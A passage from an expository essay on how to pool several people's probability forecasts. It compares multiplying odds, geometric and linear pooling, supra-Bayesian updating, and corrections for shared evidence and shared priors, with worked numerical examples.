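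Let b be the coin's chance of landing heads. After your tosses, your credence for each value of b is proportional to b⁵(1 − b)¹⁵, because that is how probable your results would be if the coin had that bias. Your friend's credence is proportional to b¹⁵(1 − b)⁵. Multiplying the two gives b²⁰(1 − b)²⁰, the credence that 20 heads in 40 tosses would support, without either of you having to tell the other how many heads came up.

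Averaging your credences gives a curve with two humps, one for a coin that usually lands tails and one for a coin that usually lands heads. The 40 tosses together support neither hump. Geometric pooling with equal weights does better, giving b¹⁰(1 − b)¹⁰. This is correctly centred on 50% but too wide, because it is the credence that only 20 tosses would support. Its standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, and with all 40 tosses it should be under 8. Upco also works if one person has tossed the coin 10 times and the other 20. It then gives the credence that all 30 tosses support, while equal-weight geometric pooling gives the credence that 15 would support.

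The example works because it meets three conditions:

- Once we know the coin's bias, one person's tosses tell us nothing about the other's.
- You and your friend agree on how probable any set of results is for each possible bias.
- Your friend started with a uniform prior.

Your friend's prior has to be uniform, but yours can be anything, because upco counts it once, as Bayes' theorem would. Your friend also has to report a credence for every possible bias. If you each reported only the probability of heads on the next toss, multiplying your odds would give the wrong answer, as it did for Neyman's practice flips.

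If your friend started from some other prior and you know what it was, you can divide it out. If you don't know it, upco gives the result you would reach by multiplying the two priors and then updating on all the tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be a sensible compromise. Suppose that before any tosses you lean towards heads, as strongly as if you had already seen one head, and your friend leans towards tails, as strongly as if they had seen one tail. Upco treats both leanings as real observations. This makes sense if your friend's leaning comes from a good argument you hadn't thought of. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that the comparison between arguments and data fails in other cases.

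### Trusting two experts at once

Their paper also contains a serious difficulty for every kind of averaging. Suppose you trust two experts enough to adopt either one's probability as your own if it were the only one you heard. If you hear both and they differ, you plan to settle somewhere in between. Dawid and colleagues proved in 1995 that you can't consistently plan to take a weighted average that gives each expert some weight, unless you are certain that the experts will never differ. Zhang extended the result to any rule that always lands strictly between two different forecasts, as long as the number of possibilities is finite. Geometric pooling is such a rule for yes-or-no questions.

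In the finite case, suppose the first expert gives the highest probability that either expert might give, say 90%. Hearing this alone takes you to 90%. By the rules of probability, your credence at that point must equal the average of the credences you might have after hearing the second expert as well, weighted by how likely you think each is. The second expert never says more than 90%, so your plan leaves you at 90% if the experts agree and takes you lower if they don't. The average can therefore be 90% only if they are certain to agree. The same argument then applies to the next highest probability, and so on down the list.

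Upco avoids the problem because its result can fall outside the range of the forecasts. If you and both experts started at 50% and the experts then found conditionally independent evidence, upco gives the credence you should have after hearing both.

A defender of geometric pooling can reply that we shouldn't take either expert's number at face value. Tammet and colleagues show that with two forecasters and independent evidence, the equal-weight geometric pool is exactly right if each forecaster reports log odds twice as large as their evidence supports. Someone who says 90% would then have evidence for only 75%. Some forecasters may well be that overconfident, but we would have to check this for the particular forecasters being pooled. The overconfidence required also grows with the size of the group, since with ten independent forecasters the geometric pool is right only if they exaggerate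 their log odds tenfold.

### The order in which you hear people

Suppose your probability for a claim is 30% and you meet two people, one at 50% and one at 80%. If you average your log odds with each person's in turn, you end at 62% if you meet the person at 50% first and 53% if you meet the other first. Averaging probabilities instead gives 60% and 52.5%, respectively. Upco multiplies the odds, so it gives 63% in either order.

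You could avoid the problem by keeping a list of everyone who has influenced you and averaging all their opinions again each time the list grows. Easwaran and colleagues point out that you would need such a list for every proposition you have a view on. This is a good reason for an individual to prefer upco as a habit. It matters much less to someone who pools a panel's forecasts all at once, since there is no order to worry about.

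Multiplying odds also doesn't help if the other people have already talked to each other. In another of their examples, you are at 80% and two colleagues are at 60%. Multiplying all three odds gives 90%. But if your colleagues compare notes before you meet them, they will both move to 69%, and multiplying your odds by both of theirs takes you to 95%, because this counts each colleague's original opinion twice.

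Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, extend the argument about order to beliefs about several related questions. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that candidates X and Y both win their elections, a 10% chance that only X wins, a 20% chance that only Y wins and a 40% chance that neither does. One newspaper columnist gives X an 80% chance and another gives Y a 60% chance. You read the column about X first and pool your own 40% for X with the columnist's 80%. You then rescale your other credences to fit by Jeffrey conditionalization, which doesn't change how likely you think Y is to win if X wins or if X loses. Then you do the same with the column about Y.

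With upco, you give a 62% chance to both candidates winning, whichever column you read first. If you average the probabilities instead, you end at 46% when you read about X first and at 48% when you read about Y first. The difference is small here, but you have the same information either way, so the order shouldn't affect the result.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always avoids such differences and also meets four conditions. The pooled credence must not jump when someone's opinion changes slightly. It must not depend on which person holds which opinion. If one person is at 50%, a higher credence from the other must raise the result. If both people are at 50%, the result must be 50%. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Wagner, which says that the order in which you hear sources is irrelevant only if each source multiplies the odds by the same factor no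 matter when you hear it.

The theorem gives a strong reason to multiply odds but a weaker reason to treat 50% as neutral. We get 50% as the neutral point from the requirement that two people at 50% should stay there and the assumption that one formula applies to every proposition. If we multiplied the odds and then divided by a fixed number suited to the question, each source would still change the odds by the same factor regardless of when we heard it, so the order of the sources still wouldn't matter.

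Upco can also preserve agreement that two questions are unrelated. Suppose one person thinks that each of two coins has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another thinks that each has a 2/3 chance, and both regard the tosses as independent. If they average their probabilities for the four outcomes, seeing the first coin land heads raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. Upco gives each outcome a probability of 1/4 and keeps the tosses independent. Geometric pooling does the same here, so this is an argument against averaging probabilities but not against averaging log odds.

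### Three forecasters at 20%

Under upco, a report of 50% on a yes-or-no question has no effect, because its likelihood ratio is 1. With more hypotheses, a report that spreads probability evenly over all of them has no effect either. This is useful if people who know nothing about a yes-or-no question say 50%. If one well-informed forecaster says 90% and ten such people say 50%, upco gives 90%, whereas the equal-weight geometric pool gives 55%.

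But people with no special knowledge of an event often have good reason to say something other than 50%. The three forecasters who each say 20% have all read published material that supports 5%. Upco multiplies their odds:

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

This is a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%. It would be right for three people who had each started at 50% and then separately found evidence against the event with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. But these forecasters started at 5%, and each one's remaining evidence favours the event by a factor of 4.75. Under Upco, each report of 20% nevertheless counts as evidence against the event, because it is below 50%. The pooled figure is therefore lower than the 5% they would have given from the published material alone. Adding more such forecasters would lower it further, to about one in a million with ten.

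Upco gives the wrong answer even when nobody has private evidence. Three people who had read only the published material would each say 5%, and upco would give the event a probability of about 1 in 6,900. In the earlier case where only the third forecaster has found something new, upco gives 0.07%, much further from the correct 20% than the geometric pool's 8%.

Easwaran and colleagues allow the break-even point to differ from 50%. When a devoted Los Angeles Clippers fan predicts whether the team will win tonight, they suggest moving it to 60%, so that only a credence above 60% counts as evidence for a win. They make a similar adjustment for friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. The friends all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so one who says 80% tells the others nothing new. Dividing out the shared prior corrects for this. For the three forecasters,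 the break-even point is 5%.

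## The case for averaging probabilities, or for using no fixed formula

Linear pooling gives 20% for the three forecasters who each say 20%, as geometric pooling does, and neither method uses the 5% that the published material supports. Linear pooling is best justified in a different situation, where the forecasts come from rival models and exactly one of the models is right.

### When exactly one model is right

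Suppose two engineers assess an old dam. One engineer's model gives it a 10% chance of failing in the coming year, and the other's gives it 0.1%. The town is sure that one of the models is right but has no idea which, so it gives each a probability of 50%. The chance of failure follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

P(failure) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

This is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities of the models. The geometric pool is much lower, at about 1%, because the engineers' odds are 1/9 and 1/999, which have a geometric mean of about 1/95.

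Suppose a failure would cost $100 million, and repairs costing $2 million would prevent one this year. At a 5.05% chance of failure, the expected loss is about $5 million, so the repairs are worth the money. At 1%, it is about $1 million, so they aren't. If the town is right about the models, it should pay for the repairs, because there is a 50% chance that the dam has a 10% chance of failing.

If the second model had given a probability of one in a billion, the linear pool would still be 5%, but the geometric pool would fall to about 1 in 95,000. The town should still pay, because the smaller number doesn't make the second model more likely to be right.

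However, 5.05% is only correct for the first year. AlexMennen, a blogger who defends linear pooling, points out that each year without a failure is evidence for the models with lower annual rates. If the dam is still standing after ten years, the probability of the first model falls from 50% to 26%, and the chance of failure in the following year falls to 2.7%. Treating 5.05% as a constant annual rate gives an expected lifetime of about 20 years, but the expected lifetimes under the two models are 10 and 1,000 years, which average to 505. For long-run questions, the town should keep both models and not just the pooled number.

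### Linear pooling as a rule of thumb

In the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, AlexMennen recommends linear pooling more widely, whenever someone wants a quick answer. One argument is that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to one. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two. If we average the log odds for each outcome separately, we get 32.5% for each, a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives 1/3 for each.

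A commenter replied that we can rescale the three figures, as geometric pooling over three outcomes does. AlexMennen objected that asking about B and C can then raise the probability of A but never lower it, just as splitting "not sunny" raised the probability of sun. So the experts' answers about B and C can't be acting as evidence about A, because evidence that might raise a probability must also have some chance of lowering it.

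The post also answers the complaint that linear pooling nearly ignores very low forecasts. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin 20 times. One expert thinks all sequences are equally likely, so gives each a probability of about one in a million. Another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something special, even though the first gave that sequence a more extreme probability.

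In one commenter's counterexample, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter used the same numbers for the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

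AlexMennen's boldest claim is that averaging log odds is never correct. One commenter tested this with a simulation in which an event's probability drifts over time and each expert sees it at a random moment. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Experts who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, which have more influence on an average of log odds.

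Another commenter imagined forecasters who know the right log odds but add random errors. If the right answer is 10% and each forecaster's odds are equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, each will say either 25% or 3.6%. With many such forecasters, averaging the log odds gives 10%, but averaging the probabilities gives 14%. AlexMennen replied that averaging log odds still isn't exactly right for a small group, since even a single noisy forecast needs adjusting. The commenter accepted this, but averaging probabilities can still be the worse rule of thumb, as it is in this example.

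Commenters also reported that averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Because of this record, AlexMennen later withdrew the description of averaging log odds as "senseless", but suggested that it did well because the forecasters were underconfident. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, which would partly correct for underconfidence. If that is the whole explanation, averaging the probabilities and then moving the result away from 50% by a suitable amount should do equally well.

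### Averages of calibrated forecasts

There is a theoretical reason to expect linear pools to be underconfident. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose two calibrated forecasters both start at 50%, and each gets an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Each will then say 80% or 20%. When they both say 80%, the linear pool is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time.

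*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the problem is general, and cites Stephen Hora's earlier proof that mixing two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity always gives an uncalibrated one. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calculates the size of the miscalibration. In the two-signal example, the pool's probabilities imply an average squared error of 0.189, but the actual average is 0.131. The difference is twice the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and the pool, so an average of calibrated forecasts is more underconfident when the forecasts disagree more.

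The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that linear pooling can still help when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because it makes the combined forecast more cautious. The results about calibrated forecasters also don't apply to the dam example, because one of the two models is wrong. If both models had given a probability of 10%, the right answer would have been 10%.

### Fairness and expected accuracy

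Linear pooling has an axiomatic defence too. Dietrich and List describe a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets two conditions: it preserves unanimity, and the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. They see the second condition as a democratic idea that can justify linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence.

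An example in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) shows why. Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, so he asks two political science professors he has never met. He also asks them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives this a positive probability, Mr. X will sensibly ignore that professor's opinion about the residence too. Under the second condition, he would have to give that professor's opinion the same weight as before.

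Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, summarises a different argument, based on accuracy. If a group adopts anything other than a linear pool, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, one of Neyman's two weather forecasters gave sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gave 75%, 5% and 20%. Their geometric pool was 75%, 15% and 10%. A linear pool with two-thirds of the weight on the second forecaster is about 70%, 15% and 15%, and both forecasters expect it to have a smaller squared error than the geometric pool.

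For a yes-or-no question, this argument gives no reason to prefer one kind of average to another, because any number between the lowest and highest forecasts is a linear pool with some set of weights. It does count against upco, which can produce a number outside that range. But it relies on what the members expect before they learn each other's opinions. Christensen's two doctors, who are 97% and 96% confident, would each expect 96.5% to be more accurate than upco's 99.9% until they learned that they had independently calculated the same dose.

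### The costs of linear pooling

Linear pooling with fixed weights is not externally Bayesian. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula, except one that follows a single expert, can have this property and also give the same probability for "A or B" whether the group pools before or after adding the probabilities of A and B. It also cites critics, including Lindley, who thought it misguided to judge formulas by such properties, because a pooled opinion is not any individual's belief and need not behave like one.

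The result of repeated averaging also depends on the order in which you meet people, because the last person always gets half the weight. In Easwaran and colleagues' example, with people at 30%, 50% and 80%, the result is 60% if the person at 80% comes last and 52.5% if the person at 50% does. Averaging all three at once gives 53.3%.

These problems matter much less for rival models. A model doesn't become more probable because you met its advocate last, so the weights should stay at one-third each. The failure of external Bayesianity also disappears once the weights shift towards the models that predicted the evidence better.

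Linear pooling can even be right not to preserve independence. In the two-coin example, seeing the first coin land heads raised the linear pool's probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. This is correct if exactly one of the two people is right about both coins, because the first result is then evidence for the person who thought heads more likely.

### Which rules can match a Bayesian

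Dawid and colleagues proved that you can't consistently plan to average two experts' probabilities if you would adopt either one's probability on hearing it alone. The town with the dam avoids this problem because it wouldn't have adopted the first engineer's 10% on hearing it alone. It would still have thought there was a 50% chance that her model was wrong.

The theorem does apply to experts who share a prior and reason correctly from different evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, ask whether any pooling rule can match a Bayesian who learns such experts' opinions. They assume that:

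- Everyone starts from the same prior, which gives every possibility a probability above zero.
- Each person learns something true that rules out some of the possibilities, and updates by Bayes' theorem.
- Everyone knows what each person might have learned.
- Each person reports a probability for every possibility, and not only for one event.

Under these assumptions, geometric pooling is the only rule that always gives the Bayesian answer. Any non-zero weights that sum to one will work. Linear pooling gives the right answer only if everybody has learned the same thing.

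Suppose two detectives both start by giving four suspects probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. One rules out the fourth suspect and the other rules out the third. Someone who knew both facts would keep the probabilities of the first two suspects in the ratio 4 to 3.

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detective | 44% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| Second detective | 50% | 38% | 0% | 13% |
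| Linear pool, equal weights | 47% | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| Upco | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric pool | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian answer | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

Geometric pooling eliminates every suspect to whom either detective assigns probability zero. Each detective's probabilities for the remaining suspects keep the ratios of the prior, and so does the pool, because the weights sum to one. In upco the weights sum to two, which squares those ratios and counts the shared prior twice. Geometric pooling works here because a single zero is enough to eliminate a suspect, a property critics usually treat as a defect.

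Baccelli and Stewart admit that full reports are a strong requirement. In their setting, anyone who sees the reports can see what each person has ruled out and apply Bayes' theorem without a pooling rule. The result is of little help with the three forecasters at 20%, who have ruled nothing out and reported on only one event.

### Treating the reports as data

The alternative to choosing a formula is to apply Bayes' theorem to the reports themselves:

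posterior odds = prior odds × P(all the reports | event) / P(all the reports | no event)

This is the supra-Bayesian approach. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler considered how a decision-maker should combine experts' opinions for use in a Bayesian analysis. Peter Morris presented *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) as the first theory of consulting experts fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability.

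The formula uses likelihoods for the whole set of reports, so it accounts for any correlation between forecasters. Suppose a decision-maker has records of two forecasters on 1,000 similar past questions, and the event happened in 50 of them. Both forecasters said 20% in 12 of those 50 cases, and in 30 of the other 950. The likelihood ratio of the two reports is (12/50)/(30/950), or 7.6, which raises the probability from 5% to 29%. A direct count gives the same answer, since the event happened in 12 of the 42 cases in which both said 20%. The linear and geometric pools would both give 20%, and upco would give 6%.

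Knowing where the reports came from can matter just as much. In Neyman's example of the monster, two experts who had looked under different beds each gave the third bed 49.98%. If they report only that number, linear pooling, geometric pooling and upco all give about 50%, but the right answer is 99.8%. If both had relied on the same look under one bed, they would have reported the same number and 50% would have been right.

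### Why critics call it impractical

The likelihoods are hard to find. With three forecasters who round to the nearest 10%, there are 1,331 possible sets of reports, and the decision-maker needs the probability of each set both if the event will happen and if it won't. Most of these sets will never have occurred. Dietrich and List say it is unclear where such a rich model could come from. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) adds that somebody must choose a real supra-Bayesian or set the prior of an imaginary one.

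Defenders reply that using a formula doesn't avoid these assumptions, because each formula gives the right answer only if the reports arose in a certain way. Morris's own *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) derives a multiplicative rule from the general theory. For a single calibrated expert, the decision-maker should multiply their own probabilities by the expert's and rescale. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) likewise derives a multiplicative pool for two people with a shared prior and conditionally independent data. This pool adjusts for the prior and reduces to plain multiplication if the prior is uniform.

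The forecasts of 10% and 0.1% show how much depends on these assumptions:

| How the two forecasts arose | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be | 5.05% (linear pool) |
| Separate evidence, starting from 50%, but both forecasters doubled their log odds | 1.04% (geometric pool) |
| Separate evidence, starting from 50% | 0.01% (upco) |
| Separate evidence, starting from a shared prior of 1% | 1.09% (upco with the prior divided out) |

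The defenders are right about what would make an answer correct, but hardly anyone can write down the full model, as the critics say. A simpler model is often possible. It could assume that all the forecasters are equally reliable and use a single number for how strongly their evidence is correlated. This requires far fewer estimates than 1,331 pairs of likelihoods, but someone still has to estimate how much of the evidence the forecasters share.

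## How shared evidence is counted more than once, and how to divide it out

Double counting happens when one piece of evidence moves the pooled result more than once because several forecasters hold it. Upco double counts whenever forecasters share evidence. If we know how strong the shared evidence is, we can calculate the error exactly and divide it out.

### Why the error grows with the group

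Suppose n forecasters have odds of o1, o2 and so on up to on, and they all read a report with a likelihood ratio of L. Each of them multiplies their own odds by L, and upco then multiplies the results together:

(o1 × L) × (o2 × L) × … × (on × L) = (o1 × o2 × … × on) × Lⁿ

There was only one report, so the last factor should be L. The pooled odds are therefore wrong by a factor of Lⁿ⁻¹. Easwaran and colleagues derive the same factor for upco with any number of hypotheses. The error comes from the pooling, since each forecaster was right to take the report into account.

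A likelihood ratio of 2 is fairly weak evidence, enough to move someone from 50% to 67%. If ten people at 50% read the same report with a ratio of 2, upco multiplies the odds by 1,024 and gives 99.9%. If the ratio is 1/2, upco gives 0.1%. Double counting therefore moves the pooled probability too far in whichever direction the shared evidence supports.

A shared starting point causes the same error, which is why upco gave about 1 in 6,900 for three people who had read only the published material. Their pooled odds were too low by a factor of 19², or 361.

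### Forecasters who have already compared notes

People can also come to share evidence by talking to each other. In the earlier example from Easwaran and colleagues, you are at 80% and hear from two colleagues at 60%. Your odds should rise from 4 to 9, or 90%. But if the colleagues first use upco on each other's credences, each colleague's odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25. Your odds then become 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25, or about 95%, the same as if you had heard from four separate people at 60%.

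Easwaran and colleagues repair this by giving each colleague a weight of one half, which means taking the square root of their odds before multiplying. The two square roots multiply to 2.25, and you end at 90% again. You could also divide by whatever the colleagues have in common. After their conversation, each has all of the other's evidence, so their common evidence supports odds of 2.25:

4 × (2.25 × 2.25) / 2.25 = 9

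The half weights work only while the colleagues agree completely. Suppose one of them reads something new with a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves to odds of 4.5. If you divide by 2.25, you reach odds of 18, or 95%, which is correct because the new item is additional evidence. With half weights you would reach only 93%, because its likelihood ratio would count as the square root of 2 instead of 2.

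Your colleagues can also mislead themselves by using upco repeatedly. If they meet a second time and use it on their new credences, they move from 69% to 84%. A third meeting takes them to 96% and a fourth to 99.8%, although neither has learned anything since the first.

Engineers face the same problem in sensor networks, where each sensor combines its estimates with its neighbours' and the same measurement can arrive by several routes. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls the resulting overconfidence "rumor propagation" or data incest. The exact remedy for two sensors is to multiply their estimates and divide once by the estimate that their common information supports. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) gives the same remedy for combining two tracks, which are running estimates of a moving object's position.

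Suppose two stations start with a shared estimate of a ship's position, worth one measurement, and each adds one measurement of its own. Each station's estimate is now worth two measurements. Multiplying the two estimates gives one that looks as precise as an estimate from four measurements, although there are only three. Dividing the product by the shared estimate leaves an estimate worth three measurements.

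Dividing out shared evidence correctly requires knowing what information a sensor and its neighbour already have in common. Exact methods keep a running record of this by tracing where every piece of information that a sensor sends or receives came from. Few people could trace the sources of their opinions in this way.

### Dividing out a shared prior

Dietrich derives the correction for a group that starts from a shared prior. Let p(h) be the shared prior for hypothesis h, let Ei be forecaster i's private evidence, and let Pi(h) be the forecaster's credence after updating on it. We want the credence of someone who has seen all the private evidence. If that evidence is conditionally independent, Bayes' theorem gives:

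pooled P(h) ∝ p(h) × P(E1 | h) × … × P(En | h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we still have to rescale the results to sum to one. The forecasters haven't told us their evidence, so we don't know the likelihoods on the right. But we can work them out, up to a constant, from how far each forecaster has moved:

P(Ei | h) = [Pi(h) / p(h)] × P(Ei)

The last factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it disappears when we rescale. Substituting the rest into the first formula gives:

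pooled P(h) ∝ P1(h) × … × Pn(h) / p(h)ⁿ⁻¹

For a yes-or-no question with n forecasters, the pooled odds are the product of everyone's odds, divided n − 1 times by the prior odds. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, explains that multiplying includes the prior information n times, once through each forecaster, and dividing removes it n − 1 times, so it counts once.

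The three forecasters who each say 20% have odds of 1/4 and a shared prior of 1/19, so their pooled odds are:

(1/4)³ / (1/19)² = 361/64 ≈ 5.64

This is a probability of about 85%. We get the same answer by starting at odds of 1/19 and multiplying by each forecaster's private likelihood ratio of 4.75. Three people who all think an event unlikely can together have evidence that makes it likely, because each has seen something that raises the odds almost fivefold, and three separate items of that strength raise them by a factor of 107. If the three had all seen the same item, the answer would still be 20%.

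The formula also gives the correct 20% when only the third forecaster has found something new. When nobody has private evidence, it leaves the group at its prior of 5%. Dietrich and List use this last requirement to set the calibrating factor in multiplicative pooling, which must be proportional to 1/p(h)ⁿ⁻¹.

Including the prior also removes most of the conflict between external and individualwise Bayesianity. Suppose the forecasters at 10% and 50% share a prior of 20%, or odds of 1/4. Their pooled odds are (1/9 × 1)/(1/4) = 4/9, or 31%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 6 then appears.

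| Who reads the report | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group, after pooling | 4/9 × 6 | 73% |
| Only the first forecaster, before pooling | (6/9 × 1) / (1/4) | 73% |
| Both forecasters, before pooling | (6/9 × 6) / (6/4) | 73% |

In the last row, the report has become part of the shared evidence, so it raises the prior odds as well as both forecasters' odds. A rule that uses only current credences cannot make this adjustment, because you can't tell from the credences whether one report or two caused the changes. Dietrich proves that a rule that does make the adjustment passes both tests, as long as the group settles any disagreement about the prior by an externally Bayesian rule.

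### How much depends on the prior

The corrected answer is very sensitive to the shared prior. The table shows what the formula gives if every forecaster says 20%.

| Shared prior | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.0001% |
| 25% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 33% | 85% |
| 10% | 56% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 85% | 99.9997% |
| 1% | 99.4% | over 99.9999% |

The first row is upco, the special case with a prior of 50%. With ten forecasters, raising the prior from 15% to 25% changes the pooled forecast from very likely to very unlikely.

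Dietrich explains that the pooled probability falls as the prior rises because the reports are held fixed. If three people say 20%, a higher prior means that their private evidence must have been weaker or counted against the event. Shared evidence that doubled the prior odds would also double each forecaster's odds, so the pooled odds would rise by a factor of 2³/2², or 2, as they should.

In log odds, the formula is:

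pooled log odds = sum of the forecasters' log odds − (n − 1) × prior log odds

An error that doubles one forecaster's odds also doubles the pooled odds, but an error that doubles the prior odds makes the pooled odds too low by a factor of 4 with three forecasters and 512 with ten. We also usually know least about the prior, since forecasters publish their conclusions much more often than the probability they would give without their private evidence. If we know only that the published material supports a prior between 3% and 8%, the three forecasters' pooled probability could be anywhere from 67% to 94%.

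This is a serious practical objection to the formula, but leaving the prior out doesn't avoid it. When private evidence is separate, upco is right only if the prior is 50%. The equal-weight geometric pool agrees with the formula only if the prior equals the pool. For the three forecasters, that would mean a prior of 20%, and they would then have no net private evidence.

### Break-even points

Dividing out the prior changes which reported credence counts as no evidence either way. In the corrected formula, each forecaster after the first multiplies the odds by their own odds divided by the prior odds, so a report equal to the prior has no effect, a higher report counts as evidence for the event, and a lower one counts as evidence against it.

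Easwaran and colleagues reach the same formula by this route. Take their beach example, in which the break-even point is 80%. Suppose you have no other information and two friends, who have seen different forecasts, both say 90%. Your odds start at 4, and each friend multiplies them by 9/4:

4 × 9/4 × 9/4 = 20.25

This is a 95% chance of sun, whereas upco would give 99.7%. A friend's forecast of 70% is evidence for cloud, although upco would treat it as evidence for sun.

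The correction is equivalent to adding imaginary people. Moving a colleague's break-even point to 60% has the same effect as adding someone who says 40%. For the three forecasters, dividing out the 5% prior twice has the same effect as adding two people who say 95%.

If the break-even point for a colleague is your own credence, you adopt whatever credence the colleague reports. This makes sense if the two of you had the same evidence and your colleague then found more. With two such colleagues, your new credence can go beyond both of theirs. If you are at 70% and both come back at 80% with separate evidence, you should move to 87%. You would have adopted 80% after hearing from either one alone, which is the kind of trust in experts that averaging rules could not accommodate.

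A break-even point can also move for reasons unrelated to shared evidence. Easwaran and colleagues moved it to 60% for the Los Angeles Clippers fan because she is over-optimistic. Over-optimism and shared evidence can also occur together. Suppose the team wins 40% of its games, which gives you odds of 2/3, but the fan says 60% even when she has no particular news. If she says 70% tonight, you divide her odds of 7/3 by her usual 3/2 and multiply by your own 2/3, which gives 51%. Treating 40% as her break-even point would have given 70%.

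With more than two hypotheses, the break-even point is a set of probabilities, one for each hypothesis. Plain upco makes them equal, so the result depends on how we divide the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are A and B, A breaks even at 1/2, but if we split A into two parts, each of the three hypotheses gets 1/3, so A as a whole breaks even at 2/3. Dividing by the actual shared prior solves this problem, because someone who reports the prior then has no effect on the result, however finely we divide the hypotheses.

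### Forecasters with different priors

People with the same published material may disagree about what it supports. Dietrich gives a more general formula for this case, which in odds is:

pooled odds = group's prior odds × (o1/b1) × (o2/b2) × … × (on/bn)

Here o is a forecaster's current odds, and b is the odds the same forecaster would give on the shared evidence alone. The ratio o/b measures the strength of that forecaster's private evidence, as the forecaster judges it.

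The word "prior" is slightly misleading, as Dietrich notes, because the private evidence may have come first. The prior we need is the probability a forecaster would give if she knew only what everyone in the group knows. If she learned something at work years before reading the published material, her probability from last year would already reflect that private evidence, so it would be the wrong number to use.

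Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest several ways to find out someone's prior. People often volunteer it when they say they used to think one thing and now think another. A scientific field may have a conventional prior, or two people may have such similar backgrounds that we can assume they started with the same one. These methods give only rough estimates, but our estimates of people's current credences are often rough too.

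The group also needs a prior of its own. It could use a uniform one or appoint somebody to choose, but Dietrich prefers to pool the members' priors. This is easier than the original problem because all the priors rest on the same evidence. Nobody deserves extra weight for knowing more, and if everyone has the same prior, the group has good reason to adopt it. Geometric pooling suits these conditions, so Dietrich recommends it for the priors, with equal weights if there is no reason to think that some members interpret the evidence better than others.

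Suppose the three forecasters at 20% give priors of 2%, 5% and 10%. Their private likelihood ratios are then 12.25, 4.75 and 2.25, which multiply to about 131. The geometric pool of the priors is 4.7%, which gives a final answer of 87%. The plain average of the priors is 5.7%, which gives 89%. The choice of average makes little difference here because the group's prior enters the formula only once.

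Dietrich also suggests that a group can often leave out its own prior and multiply only the ratios, because the combined private evidence will usually outweigh the prior. Leaving the prior out has the same effect as setting it to 50%, so this isn't safe for unlikely events. In the example, it would give odds of 131 to 1, or 99.2%.

All versions of the formula accept each person's own reading of their private evidence. Dietrich defends this by pointing out that nobody else has seen that evidence. One juror may notice a smile that the others wouldn't have recognised as suspicious, and may be unable to describe it well enough for them to judge. But the formula removes only double counting and doesn't adjust for the quality of the evidence, so somebody who moves from 5% to 20% because of a worthless rumour has exactly as much influence as somebody who does so because of a careful experiment.

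### Evidence that only some forecasters share

So far, each piece of evidence has belonged either to everyone or to one person. Groups of three or more can also have subgroup evidence, which is held by at least two forecasters but not all of them. In Dietrich's example, three jurors have all read the charge. The first has also heard one witness and noticed that the defendant seemed nervous. The second has heard a different witness and seen the defendant smile. The third has heard both witnesses and talked to the defendant in private.

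Dietrich proves that subgroup evidence violates the independence assumption behind the formula. Suppose the separate items of evidence, such as the two testimonies and the smile, are conditionally independent. Then the jurors' bodies of private evidence are conditionally independent if and only if there is no subgroup evidence.

Jurors 1 and 3 both heard the first witness's testimony. Suppose this testimony had a 30% chance of occurring if the defendant is guilty. The probability that both jurors have the evidence they do, given guilt, includes this 30% once, because there was only one testimony, but multiplying the jurors' separate probabilities counts it twice. The true joint probability is therefore the product divided by 0.3, which is more than three times as large, so the two bodies of evidence are positively correlated even once we know that the defendant is guilty.

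The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose three forecasters again start from published material that supports odds of 1/19, and have the following additional evidence:

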